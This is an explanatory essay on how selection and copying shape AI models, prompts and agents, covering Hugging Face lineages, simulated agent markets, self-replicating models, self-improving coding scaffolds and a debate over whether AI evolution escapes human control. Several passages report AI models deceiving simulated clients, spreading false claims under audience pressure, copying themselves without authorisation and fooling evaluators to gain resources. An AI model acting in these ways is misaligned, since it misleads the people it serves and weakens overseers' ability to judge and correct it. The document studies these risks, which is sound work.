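In the model, the variety a line keeps depends on the number of real examples in each generation and hardly at all on their share of the training data. With m real examples per generation and a much larger number of generated ones, the line keeps about 2m/(2m + 1) of its original variety. One real example keeps two-thirds and ten keep 95%, whether the generated set contains thousands of examples or millions. Preserving a particular rare skill takes many more real examples, because an item that appears once in 10,000 real examples has only a 63% chance of appearing at all in a batch of 10,000.

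A fine-tuned model can inherit less from its parent's output than from its parent's weights. If it copies the weights, it starts with the parent's rare skills as well as the common ones, though further training may overwrite them. A model that starts from a different base and trains only on the parent's output learns what that sample contains, plus any traits passed on through subliminal learning.

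### Averaging, merging and incompatibility

Gilestro proves that a child trained on the pooled output of several parents is no more likely to keep a rare skill than one trained on the output of a single parent chosen at random. Pooling raises the chance that at least one parent has the skill, but it also makes the skill a smaller share of the training data, and for rare skills the two effects cancel. For example, if one parent in four handles customs questions, and those questions make up 4% of its output, they make up 1% of the pool.

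Biologists call this blending inheritance. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that if offspring are averages of their parents, every cross halves a rare improvement until it disappears. The objection doesn't hold for genes, because a child inherits a gene whole or not at all.

Merging weights can do better than this. Gilestro trained three adapters on the same frozen base, each for a different kind of task (list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic), and combined them. On easy tasks, the merged model scored 0.65 against 0.59 for the best of its three parents with a small base, and 0.87 against 0.81 with a larger one. It was also the only kind of model that was competent at all three tasks. Population geneticists call this the Fisher–Muller effect. Recombination lets a single descendant inherit improvements that arose in different lines, which would otherwise compete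 until one was lost.

On harder tasks, averaging diluted the specialists' skills again. The averaged model scored 0.41, no better than the best specialist, while a system that kept the specialists separate and sent each question to the right one scored 0.50. That system inherits each skill whole, much as offspring inherit genes, but it is a collection of models that grows with every added skill.

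Some pairs of models cannot be merged without damage. Gilestro's experiments suggest that the cause is contradictory habits in the parents rather than how far their weights have diverged. He taught copies of a small image classifier different names for some of the same classes. As the share of renamed classes rose, the merged model's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03. By contrast, language models that had learned unrelated tasks merged better after 12 passes through their training data than after one. Damage occurs when one parent has learned to answer a kind of question with "yes" or "no" and the other with "1" or "2", since a merged model can't do both. Across 39 pairs of models, the share of questions on which the parents disagreed predicted the damage moderately well, while the distance between their weights had no detectable predictive value.

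Conflict between skills does not explain all of the harm from merging. In a longer experiment, three lines of adapters on one base model each learned six skills over six generations. Lines that never merged reached an average score of 0.80. Lines that had to merge with another line in every generation fell to 0.27, even when the skills with conflicting answer formats came only at the end. Lines that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier ended at 0.66, and lines that could refuse a bad merge ended at 0.79.

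Gilestro also added selection to this experiment by replacing the worst line with a copy of the best after every generation. Average scores rose faster at first but ended at about the same level, because every line was going to learn all six skills anyway and there were only three lines to choose from.

Developers can combine traits from different fine-tunes by merging them, much as they borrow passages from one prompt for another. Merging is less flexible than pasting text into a prompt, because averaging weights works only for models whose weight tables have the same shape, and in practice only for models with a common base. Laufer and colleagues found that merging was considerably rarer than other ways of deriving models.

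### How many fine-tunes have descendants

Hugging Face passed three million models by 2026, according to Gilestro. Very few of these models can be parents of later fine-tunes. In Laufer and colleagues' data, 40,922 fine-tunes had another fine-tune as their parent. Even if each had a different parent, only 21% of the 191,072 recorded fine-tunes would have fine-tuned children. The real share must be lower because many of these fine-tunes share parents. The number of sibling pairs among them implies that each had almost 580 siblings on average. Adapters and quantised copies are even less likely to have children.

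Parenthood is just as concentrated across the whole collection. Two fine-tunes picked at random have the same parent about once in 150 times, as they would if 150 equally popular models had produced all 191,072 fine-tunes. The effective number of parents is therefore about 150, by the diversity index used earlier for effective population size. The parents also include different kinds of model. FLUX.1-dev, which has the most recorded children, generates images, so it is not an alternative to a customer-service model for someone choosing what to fine-tune.

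These figures are incomplete. Many uploaders never name a parent, recent models had little time to acquire children before the researchers took their snapshot, and companies make fine-tunes that never appear on a public site. Complete records would add links and might add many long private lineages. But the number of parents would reach the millions only if those records looked very different from the public ones.

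A fine-tuned model that no one builds on may still serve many customers, but it passes nothing on through its weights. Most recorded choices about which weights to build on are choices among base models, and a useful or harmful behavior that arises in a fine-tuned model usually stops there. It can still reach the next base model if that model is trained on saved conversations, but no family tree on Hugging Face would show this.

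## Experiments that copy, alter and select agents

The records on Hugging Face show which models people built on, but not why they chose those models or what would have happened if they had chosen at random. In an experiment, researchers can find out both, because they decide how copying works, keep a complete family tree, and can run a similar population without selection.

### Two markets for arithmetic

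*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, by Charlie Pilgrim and colleagues, describes the experiment closest to the turnover of prompts in deployed agents. Its agents differ only in their system prompts, and they sell answers to arithmetic problems. Each run has 20 agents and lasts 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents get the same problem, which is to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. The researchers turned off Claude's extended thinking, so any working an agent does appears in its output and adds to its token count.

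Every population descends from one plain prompt that describes the model as an assistant for an arithmetic service, with instructions to submit its answer using a tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 20 variations on this prompt to produce the founders, and it also altered the copies that replaced bankrupt agents. For this step, the researchers asked it for variation and did not mention accuracy, cost or payment. The agents did not know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not plan how to stay in business.

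An agent in either market earns 100 units for any answer. In the accuracy market, each wrong answer costs 500 units and tokens are free. An agent must be right 80% of the time to break even, and a founder that is always wrong goes bankrupt in the third round. In the token market, wrong answers carry no fine but each output token costs 1 unit, so an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. The neutral runs have no payments, and the two agents that leave each round and the agents whose prompts replace theirs are chosen at random. The researchers ran each version ten times, and the table gives the averages.

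| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Replacements per run | about 18 | about 50 | 50 |
| Founders with descendants at the end (of 20) | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of the largest founder's line at the end | 47% | 93% | 32% |

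The populations moved in opposite directions, and every token-market run ended at or below every accuracy-market run on both measures. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

The final prompts are easy to interpret. Those from the accuracy market contain instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations, while those from the token market contain lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

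### A trait that nobody priced

The token market did not penalize correct answers, but accuracy fell by almost three-quarters because agents that used fewer tokens also tended to be less accurate. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It was 0.78 in the neutral runs, so selection did not create it. Multiplying five-digit numbers takes several steps, and Claude gets the answer right more often when it writes out the steps.

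Biologists call these correlated traits. Selection on one also changes the other, even if the other has no effect on survival. For example, chicken breeders who selected for fast growth also got birds with weak legs. In the two-trait version of the breeder's equation, the change in the second trait equals the change in the first multiplied by a slope. The slope is how much the inherited part of the second trait differs for each unit of difference in the first.

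Such a slope can predict poorly under different conditions. In the accuracy market, the population gained about 0.44 percentage points of accuracy for each extra token. In the token market, it lost about 0.18 points for each token saved, partly because accuracy started at 37% and could not fall below zero. Using the first slope to predict the second market would have overestimated the loss of accuracy by a factor of more than two. Pilgrim and colleagues chose this pair of traits because it is well known, and they expect other correlations to be harder to anticipate.

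The same thing could happen to the firm with the parcel agent. If it keeps dropping the templates with the most expensive conversations, the survivors may be the ones that skip the tracking page. The firm would notice if it checked whether parcels arrived, whereas the simulated token market paid for answers whether or not they were right. Pilgrim and colleagues note that most real systems charge for tokens or limit them, and that many customers cannot or do not check the work they receive. They have not yet tested a market that charges for both tokens and errors, which would be closer to how most businesses work.

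They also compare the cheap, useless agents to Hendrycks's selfish ones. This fits his definition, since these prompts spread at the customer's expense and no agent intended it.

### Separating selection from rewriting

A population can also change because the person or model altering the copies tends to alter them in a particular direction. This mutation bias belongs to the transmission term in Price's equation. An earlier experiment did not establish how much of its result came from mutation bias.

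Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a game in which one player gives away part of its money and the recipient gets double. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each player is better off keeping its own money. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents stayed and six new ones replaced the rest. Each new agent wrote its strategy after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. Each run lasted ten generations, and each of three models had five runs.

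In three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agents became much more cooperative. With GPT-4o, cooperation declined slightly in every run, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash it rose in several runs before collapsing. Selection may explain part of the increase with Claude, because in the best run the more generous agents survived in six of the generations. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If Claude tends to make strategies more generous whenever it rewrites them, donations would rise even if the survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes raised this possibility but left testing it to later work. Their agents also knew that the best half would survive, so they could plan for it.

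In Pilgrim's neutral runs, which provide such a test for arithmetic prompts, accuracy rose by 29 points without any selection. The rise was statistically significant before correction for the number of tests (p = 0.039) but not after (p = 0.117), and ten runs are too few to rule out a bias of this size. Claude may well tend to make prompts longer and more careful when asked for variation.

Even so, mutation bias probably explains only a small part of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market. The neutral runs had 50 rewrites each, compared with about 18 in the accuracy market. If each rewrite adds the same amount of bias, the bias would account for about 11 of the 57 points. Final accuracy also differed significantly between the accuracy market and the neutral runs (p = 0.041), though token use did not. The token market result is the most secure, because any bias in the neutral runs was towards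 longer prompts and better answers, and selection had to overcome it.

Mutation bias can also reduce variation. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky had language models alter a small program that steers an agent around a grid. Each chain had 300 successive changes, and every valid change was kept, good or bad. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a structure that had already appeared, with only details such as "left" or "right" swapped. Changing the model or the wording of the instruction altered the speed of this convergence but did not prevent it. A traditional method that replaces random parts of the program did not converge to a comparable degree, so the small size of the programming language cannot fully explain the result.

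Two firms that ask the same model to vary their prompts could therefore end up with similar prompts, even if neither copied the other and customers had no preference. Someone who saw only the final versions might conclude that the market had selected those prompts.

### How little turnover the change took

In the accuracy market, an average of 0.74 agents went bankrupt per round, so replacements over a run added up to slightly less than one population. In the token market, the average was 1.99 per round, or about two and a half populations over a run. The payment rules help explain the difference. The average agent in the accuracy market earns 70 units per round at 94% accuracy and is in little danger of bankruptcy, while the average agent in the token market still loses 60 units per round at 160 tokens per answer, so bankruptcies continue.

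The runs also span few generations. In the neutral runs, where parents are chosen at random, the average final prompt should be about two and a half copying steps from its founder. The market runs may differ somewhat, since only the five most profitable agents can be parents.

The population could change this quickly partly because its founders already differed greatly. In a simplified case, seven of the 20 founders always answer correctly and the other 13 never do. All 13 go bankrupt in the third round, and if their replacements are as good as their parents, accuracy rises from 35% to 100% after 13 replacements. The real runs needed a few more replacements, and an average of five founding lines survived, roughly as expected if some copies were worse than their parents.

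Selection was also very strong. In the token market, the most successful founder's line grew from one agent in 20 to 93% of the population, which multiplied its odds about 250 times. Some of that increase comes from choosing the largest line after the run, but in the neutral runs, luck alone multiplied the largest line's odds only about ninefold.

The experiment therefore shows that selection can work without a million agents or hundreds of generations when variants differ this much and failure removes them this quickly. By Kimura's formula, however, a variant that leaves only 5% more copies than its rivals has an 11% chance of taking over a population of 20, compared with 5% for a variant with no advantage. Large populations and many generations still matter for slight improvements, and for complicated traits that selection has to build from many small steps.

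The copying rule also guarantees that the simulation fills every gap immediately, with access to every agent's exact profit and prompt. No newcomer writes a prompt from scratch, and no owner repairs a failing agent or keeps it going at a loss. The rule leaves some room for luck because it ranks agents by profit per round played. In the accuracy market, a newcomer with one correct answer ranks level with an agent that has answered correctly 20 times in a row.

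Pilgrim and colleagues describe these rules as simple rather than realistic, which leaves open how closely real markets resemble them. They used a single model and adjusted the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction in a pilot. Their results show that selection among prompts can work under one set of conditions, but not how common those conditions are.

### Models that produce their own offspring

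In Pilgrim's markets, the simulation does the copying, so even a useless agent can have descendants. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) had the models do more of the copying themselves. The inherited material, or genome, is a computer program of 1,791 characters. When run, it trains a new language model to recite the program's text. The recitation becomes the genome of the model's offspring, and any error in it is a mutation. A surrounding program, which Hintze calls the box, runs each genome and prompts each model but does not choose or correct the text.

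Hintze followed one line for three generations and took 20 offspring from each. In successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the offspring were exact copies. The other 17 all had errors that stopped them from reproducing, so no descendant could inherit their variations. One, for instance, saved its model as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", so the box could not find it.

Hintze added about a thousand characters of comments, which the computer ignores, so that mutations could occur there harmlessly. One offspring then had "evs." in place of "ever" in a comment. All 20 of its offspring carried the same error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those. This is heredity in Lewontin's strict sense, because the descendants shared an error with their parent that the rest of the population lacked.

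Edits are much more likely to leave a prompt usable than a program, because an agent can usually follow a misspelt instruction. This makes prompts better suited to selection than Hintze's first genome.

To test selection, Hintze built a genome that copied itself badly and had 48 lines that mutations could change without breaking it. A population of 100 models competed under a fixed computing budget, and each model could use any computation left over from its own training to produce offspring. Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies among a model's offspring rose from 5.5% to 92%. Two mutations produced this improvement, one that enlarged the network and one that made it learn faster. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both.

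In an earlier attempt, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to reproduce, without considering whether their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its model used extremely few resources, and in generation 17 it was the parent in 99 of 100 draws. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. Pilgrim's token market also favoured low cost regardless of quality, but its agents did not have to copy themselves, so their lines could continue after they had stopped being useful.

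Hintze also tried passing on the weights directly, with a program that copied them and made small random changes. Many populations died out as harmful changes accumulated. In 12 others, a mutation turned the instruction for changing the weights into a comment, so every later copy was exact and evolution stopped. Copying a model's weight file, however many times, likewise produces no new variation for selection to act on.

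Reproduction by training still takes a lot of computation for a useful language model. Hintze had Qwen3 0.6B, one of the smallest, train a child from scratch on text that the parent wrote. After two billion tokens and about two days on a data-centre chip, the child reproduced the genome well but had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Training 100 children on five times as much text would take roughly four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. For now, copying a file and editing the text around the model produces variants of deployed agents with much less computation.

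### Scaffolds selected on coding tests

Selection can improve both arithmetic prompts and working scaffolds. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 steps, the system picks a parent from an archive of all earlier working agents. The parent studies records of its test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. The base model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main run, stays the same.

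Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, but an agent's chance falls with each child it already has. No agent leaves the archive, so selection works only through differences in reproduction, whereas in Pilgrim's markets it is driven by bankruptcies.

The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise tools for editing files and a routine that made several attempts at a task and picked the best.

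Two comparison runs each removed one part of the design, and both did worse than the full system. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so improved agents did not design their successors. The other kept no archive and always edited the latest working version, much as in Karten's *Continual Harness*. The archive helped because a promising change does not always improve the score immediately. Two versions in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a rule that kept only the top scorer would have discarded them.

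The selected scaffold also kept its advantage on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, against 19.0% for the original scaffold, and with OpenAI's o3-mini it solved 33.0% against 23.0%. A new base model can wipe out the advantage of a prompt, but better editing tools apparently help more than one model. Selection could therefore build up such improvements over several changes of model.

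Each run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, or about four hours per new agent. Copying the code takes seconds, so nearly all of this time is spent writing the change and testing the result. When selection depends on a careful test, each generation must last at least as long as the test.

Zhang and colleagues chose the tests and the rule for selecting parent agents, and the agents could not change either. They warn that if the tests leave out safety, repeated rounds could amplify unsafe behaviour, though they found no sign of harmful behaviour in their own agents. Later systems changed the selection rule. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on clades, each made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent can therefore be rated as promising because of how its descendants perform.

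### Rewriting and training under competition

Some experiments described in evolutionary terms have no population of variants. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each agent knew its real abilities and pitched to a simulated client who saw only what the bidders claimed. Afterwards the agent reviewed the session and rewrote its own instructions once.

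When the researchers neither allowed nor forbade deception, that single rewrite raised the six models' average win rate from about 6% to 37%, and the share of their turns that contained a deceptive claim from 48% to 63%. The models were already dishonest before any rewriting, each making at least one false claim in 84% or more of its sessions.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in biology means a strategy that rare alternatives cannot displace once nearly everyone uses it. Testing this would have required a population of deceptive bidders, a few honest newcomers and a rule by which winners leave more copies. Their agents left no copies, so the result concerns what an agent learns from losing. This can be just as worrying, and learning can work faster than selection, as in Lo and Zhao's model.

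Training can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou had two small open models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated audiences chose between pairs of texts, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. Harmful behaviour became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour that they checked. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing false information rose from 1.7% to 4.8% under one training method. For Llama, that share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

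This design involves some selection, because only the winning texts shape the next version of the model. But each method produces a single successor to each model, so no model leaves more descendants than another. El and Zou compared the trained models with their untrained versions. A further version trained on randomly chosen texts would show how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from training a model on its own writing. It would serve as a control, like the neutral runs in Pilgrim's study.

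### Inheritance from neighbours

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents search for food, die of hunger or old age, and can spend energy to produce offspring. A child inherits its parent's personality traits with small changes. Agents can also leave written notes, which outlast them and which any later agent can find and edit, so an idea could spread even if its author had no children. In one run, some agents left orders to report to a command post, and others answered with manifestos for independence. The researchers built the rules for varying and selecting personality into the simulator, but they left the contents of the notes to the agents.

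*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated selection through imitation, without parent agents. Each of 512 simulated users had an assistant that was built on one of three models and told to be either selfish or public-spirited. The assistants played games in which cooperation benefits the group but disadvantages the individual. Each user then looked at a randomly chosen peer and was more likely to copy that peer's model and attitude if the peer had earned more. No user dropped out, so all turnover came from users changing their assistant's model or attitude.

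In larger groups, selfish assistants came to dominate and total earnings were low. The rules of one of the games show why. Each contribution doubles in value, and the group shares the result equally. A player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Keeping the unit therefore gains the player half a unit in the small group and almost a whole unit in the large one. Users compare their earnings with peers from the whole population, not just their own group, so selfish assistants are further ahead on average when groups are large, and more users copy them.

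Willis and colleagues assumed that people would not know the exact strategy their assistants followed, so users copied only the model and the general attitude. An unusually good strategy therefore could not pass from one user to another and improve along the way. Selection could only change the shares of the six combinations of model and attitude that the researchers supplied.

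## What markets select, and who controls the copying

In Pilgrim's simulated markets, a program replaced every bankrupt agent with an altered copy of a profitable one. In real markets, customers choose which agents to pay for, and sellers and other developers then decide whether to base new templates on the successful ones.

### From a sale to a descendant

Suppose 40 shops switch from the firm with the parcel agent to a rival. If the rival serves all its customers from one template, it starts more instances, but the template has no descendants. If the rival instead adapts a standard prompt for each shop, the 40 sales produce 40 new templates. It can later compare them and make the best one its new standard. Two companies with identical sales can therefore have templates of very different fitness in Lewontin's sense.

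Revenue can also pay for engineers who make new versions. But owners have little reason to change an agent that sells well and draws few complaints, while they may release a new version of a struggling one every week.

When owners cancel agents, the average quality of the rest can rise, but only as high as the best agent already on sale. Suppose ten agents resolve between 50% and 95% of queries, in steps of 5 points. If their owners cancel the worst five, the average rises from 72.5% to 85%, and if they cancel all but the best, it rises to 95%. To get higher than that, somebody has to copy an agent and improve the copy.

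Platforms can also remove an agent or a skill from their listings, for instance because it steals passwords. This stops new downloads but leaves the copies people already have and anything they have built from them. If a platform takes two months to delist a skill that spreads mainly in its first week, the delisting barely reduces the skill's fitness. Selection against inherited diseases that strike late in life is similarly weak, because most carriers have already had their children.

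Cloning comes closest to reproduction, though how much a clone inherits depends on what the cloner can see. Anyone who forks an open project gets all of its files. A competitor copying a commercial agent usually sees only what customers see, and has to write a new prompt that produces similar behaviour. Visible features therefore probably pass between firms more reliably than hidden safeguards. For example, a clone may copy the original's offer of a replacement after five days but lack its check against sending two.

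### Counting users and counting parents

A few agents can dominate a market while new templates come from many parents. Suppose one of a hundred agents handles 80% of conversations and the other 99 share the rest equally. The diversity index used earlier for effective population size gives an effective number of about 1.6 agents. But if developers derive two new templates from each of the hundred agents, the effective number of parents is 100.

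Hugging Face's records name parent models, and a few parents account for a large share of the models derived from others. This concentration reflects which models developers chose to train further, and a developer can make that choice without having run the parent for a customer.

Survival figures have a similar weakness. The share of listed skills that have gone missing and the retirement dates of base models don't show that the variants that disappeared were worse than those that stayed. Retiring a base model can stop good and bad agents alike. Selection requires that the variants' own traits affect which of them last.

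### Success that a copy does not inherit

An agent may sell well because it does its job well, or because customers trust the brand, it comes with software they already use, or it runs on a better base model than its rivals. Success in the market reliably improves the next generation of templates only when it comes from doing the job well.

Suppose a large software company bundles a support agent with its shop software. The agent settles 65% of queries and has 400 customers, while a small firm's agent settles 75% and has 40 customers. If developers clone the two agents in proportion to their customer numbers, the clones will settle about 66% of queries on average, compared with 70% for the two originals. The average falls because most of the clones inherit the large company's weaker prompt, and they do so without the bundling that won its customers.

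Within the large company, the advantage does pass on, because its next agent will come with the same software, so its line of templates can last for years and have many descendants. The company's position in the market keeps the line going, and the templates' habits spread whether or not they help.

Whether copies of a cheap agent are also cheap depends on why the original is cheap. In Pilgrim's token market, agents were cheap to run because their prompts made them terse, so copies were cheap too. If an agent is cheap because investors cover its losses, a competitor who copies its prompt doesn't get the subsidy.

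Developers can also credit a prompt for success that came from a better base model. If one firm upgrades its model a month before its competitors, customers may switch to its agent, and other developers may copy its prompt because they think it explains the success. Once everyone has upgraded, the copied prompt may turn out to be no better than the ones it replaced.

A firm can separate these causes by randomly assigning customers to variants that share a name, a price and a base model. Any lasting difference in results then comes from the prompt or the scaffold. Selection therefore probably depends most on a template's own traits inside firms that run such trials, and there the firm's staff also decide which variants to copy.

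### The comparison with domestic animals

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. House cats qualify only in part, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are still domesticated by this test. People decided what to develop and release; GPT-5 was not the offspring of a GPT-4 that had competed in the wild.

They accept that breeding meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks uses those broad conditions to show that AI will undergo natural selection, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what gets to reproduce. In the wild, animals that put their own survival first usually leave more offspring, but dog breeders often killed aggressive animals or kept them from mating, and obedience spread.

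This argument does not imply that AI systems will be safe. Breeders also produced fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich note that an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. They think the traits that spread depend on what the breeders want.

An AI that understood how people were choosing among AIs might hide its selfish motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness that selection is supposed to explain. They say a properly Darwinian account would need AIs to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers effectively selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

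Boudry and Friederich also don't think competition must make products more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, but a general-purpose AI can cause harm in many more ways, and its makers understand little about how it works.

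The aviation example works because crashes are widely reported, but a shopper who gets a reassuring but false answer about her refund may never connect that answer with the missing money.

Control over copying doesn't guarantee control over the traits that spread. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases where people keep the animals they like best and gradually change the breed without planning to. Similarly, a shop that cancels its most expensive agents to lower its bill may unintentionally end up with agents that skip the tracking page.

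### Many breeders or an ecology

In an April 2026 PNAS paper on evolvable AI, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a distinction similar to Boudry and Friederich's. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, describes a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria of success and control reproduction, and an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. Each definition combines the questions of who makes the copies and who decides what counts as success, which can have different answers.

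| Setting | Who makes the copies | What determines success |
|---|---|---|
| A firm testing its own variants | Its staff | Criteria the staff choose |
| A public skill registry | Thousands of separate developers | Each developer's own needs and tastes |
| Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs | The programs | Competition for memory and processing time |

Tierra is one of the paper's examples of an ecosystem. Its programs evolved into parasites, and then into parasites of parasites, though they never left the simulation. The paper also describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which improved its own coding scaffold, as a step towards such a scenario. Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that determined which agents became parents.

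The dispute is sharpest over the middle row of the table. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. They argue that open weights and agent templates make copying easy and let users, hobbyists and competitors all influence what spreads, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that it is still breeding when many people do it. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties with no central plan, and often without intending to. He adds that varied tastes make it less likely that AIs will all converge on one type, such as a selfish one, just as dog breeders took different breeds in different directions.

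That last point depends on how much the breeders' tastes differ. Someone who wants a sheepdog and someone who wants a lapdog will choose different puppies. But most shops that buy a support agent want low costs and satisfied customers, so thousands of independent choices could still favour the same shortcuts.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that selection continues after a developer releases a model. A company may select for docility, but platforms may then favour variants that hold people's attention, and attackers may favour those that evade filters. Boudry agrees that this can happen but attributes the harm to the people doing the choosing. He points out that tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, which can be explained without blind evolution. This is a fair answer to the claim that AI is escaping human control, but harmful variants can still spread, whether the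 cause is blind evolution or human choice.

Another disagreement is over whether selecting for intelligence makes AI harder to control. Farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which did not affect whether people could control them. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that this narrows the gap in intelligence that lets people control AI. Boudry points to chess programs, which have long played better than any human without becoming harder to control. But chess programs only choose moves, while an agent that can issue refunds and edit files has more ways to cause trouble as it becomes more capable, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone.

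The two sides continued the exchange in PNAS in July. Müller and colleagues stressed that breeders will be able to judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and that making a system more useful can make it harder to control. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts the first point but denies that it is new, because breeders chose dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. His paper with Friederich gives the example of potato breeders, who sometimes got poisonous plants when a dormant gene became active again. Unlike a breeder, who can destroy a bad crop, a developer who discovers a fault in an open template cannot recall the copies.

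They also differ on how much caution uncertainty justifies. Müller and colleagues argue that policy should address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion, because these include the collapse of society. Boudry replies that excessive precaution also does harm, citing opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified rice.

Boudry largely agrees with Müller and colleagues about self-replicating AI. AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, sometimes without authorisation, which Müller and colleagues see as a possible route to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), a version of his earlier essay, he also agrees that the debate about AI risk focuses too much on the threshold of human-level intelligence. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological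 Research, Müller and colleagues want centralised human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". Such control would be hard to reconcile with open weights and public templates, which anyone can copy today.

Both sides also accept that imperfect attempts to remove evolving AIs would favour the ones that escape removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long arms race without catastrophe, like the one between antivirus companies and the makers of computer viruses. Ordinary delisting can have the same selective effect. If a platform's scanner catches nine malicious skills in ten and attackers copy the ones that got through, the next batch will be harder to catch.

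### Selfish or eager to please

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that natural selection makes organisms compete for resources, whereas people select AI for its usefulness. The most likely problem is therefore a submissive or sycophantic system rather than one that tries to dominate its users, so *selfishness* may be the wrong name for it.

Hendrycks's definition of selfishness complicates this contrast because it doesn't require intention. If an agent tells customers what they want to hear and gets copied for it at their expense, it is sycophantic in the ordinary sense and selfish in his. Boudry and Friederich find such language misleading. They write that one could equally say the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears, but that the breeders' taste for floppy ears already fully explains the trait.

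Spaniel breeders got the ears they wanted, but customers of a flattering agent wanted correct information and got flattery. For such an agent, it helps to ask which trait led to it being copied and who was harmed as a result. The answer doesn't imply that the agent has a hidden desire to spread.

### When evaluators can be fooled

Harris shows mathematically how deception could spread without any such desire. In his model of self-designing AIs, the possible programs form an endlessly branching tree. Each program determines which successors it proposes and the probability of each. People control only a program's fitness, f, through the computing power they allocate.

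A program's long-run success depends on its whole line of descent. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent,

g = lim Z(t)^(1/t)

where Z(t) is the size of the line after t generations and the limit is taken as t grows. If a line keeps doubling, g is 2. A highly capable AI that designs poor successors may receive a lot of computing power at first, but its line will shrink to a negligible share if another has a larger exponent.

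To study deception, Harris splits fitness into two parts:

f = f_C + f_D

The first part is what an AI earns through real capability, and the second is what it earns by misleading its evaluators. He keeps his earlier assumptions that fitness is limited and that some copies are exact, and adds that successors inherit the two traits independently. Under these assumptions, he proves that the average of each part rises to its highest reachable value, so selection favours the most capable AIs and the most effective deceivers at the same time.

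Suppose an AI can gain up to 10 units of computing power through capability and up to 3 more through deception. An AI with the maximum of both gets 13, while an equally capable honest one gets 10. If both make exact copies of themselves, the ratio of deceptive to honest copies grows by a factor of 1.3 per generation, or about 190 over 20 generations.

Some variants happen to make evaluators overrate them, and the evaluators give those variants more computing power. This is the gradual build-up that Boudry and Friederich said a Darwinian account would need, and it doesn't presuppose selfishness. Boudry argues that in practice deception lowers an AI's fitness, because companies retrain models when they find it. In Harris's terms, f_D would then be negative for deception that people detect but could still be positive for deception they miss, so a company that catches only clumsy deception may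 favour subtle deception.

The result depends heavily on adding the two parts together. If evaluators gave nothing to any AI they caught lying, or if deceptive AIs were worse at designing successors, honest AIs might win. The model also leaves out communication between AIs and the merging or reuse of earlier work, all of which are common among today's prompts and fine-tunes. Its AIs do not adjust their designs to how their human evaluators behave.

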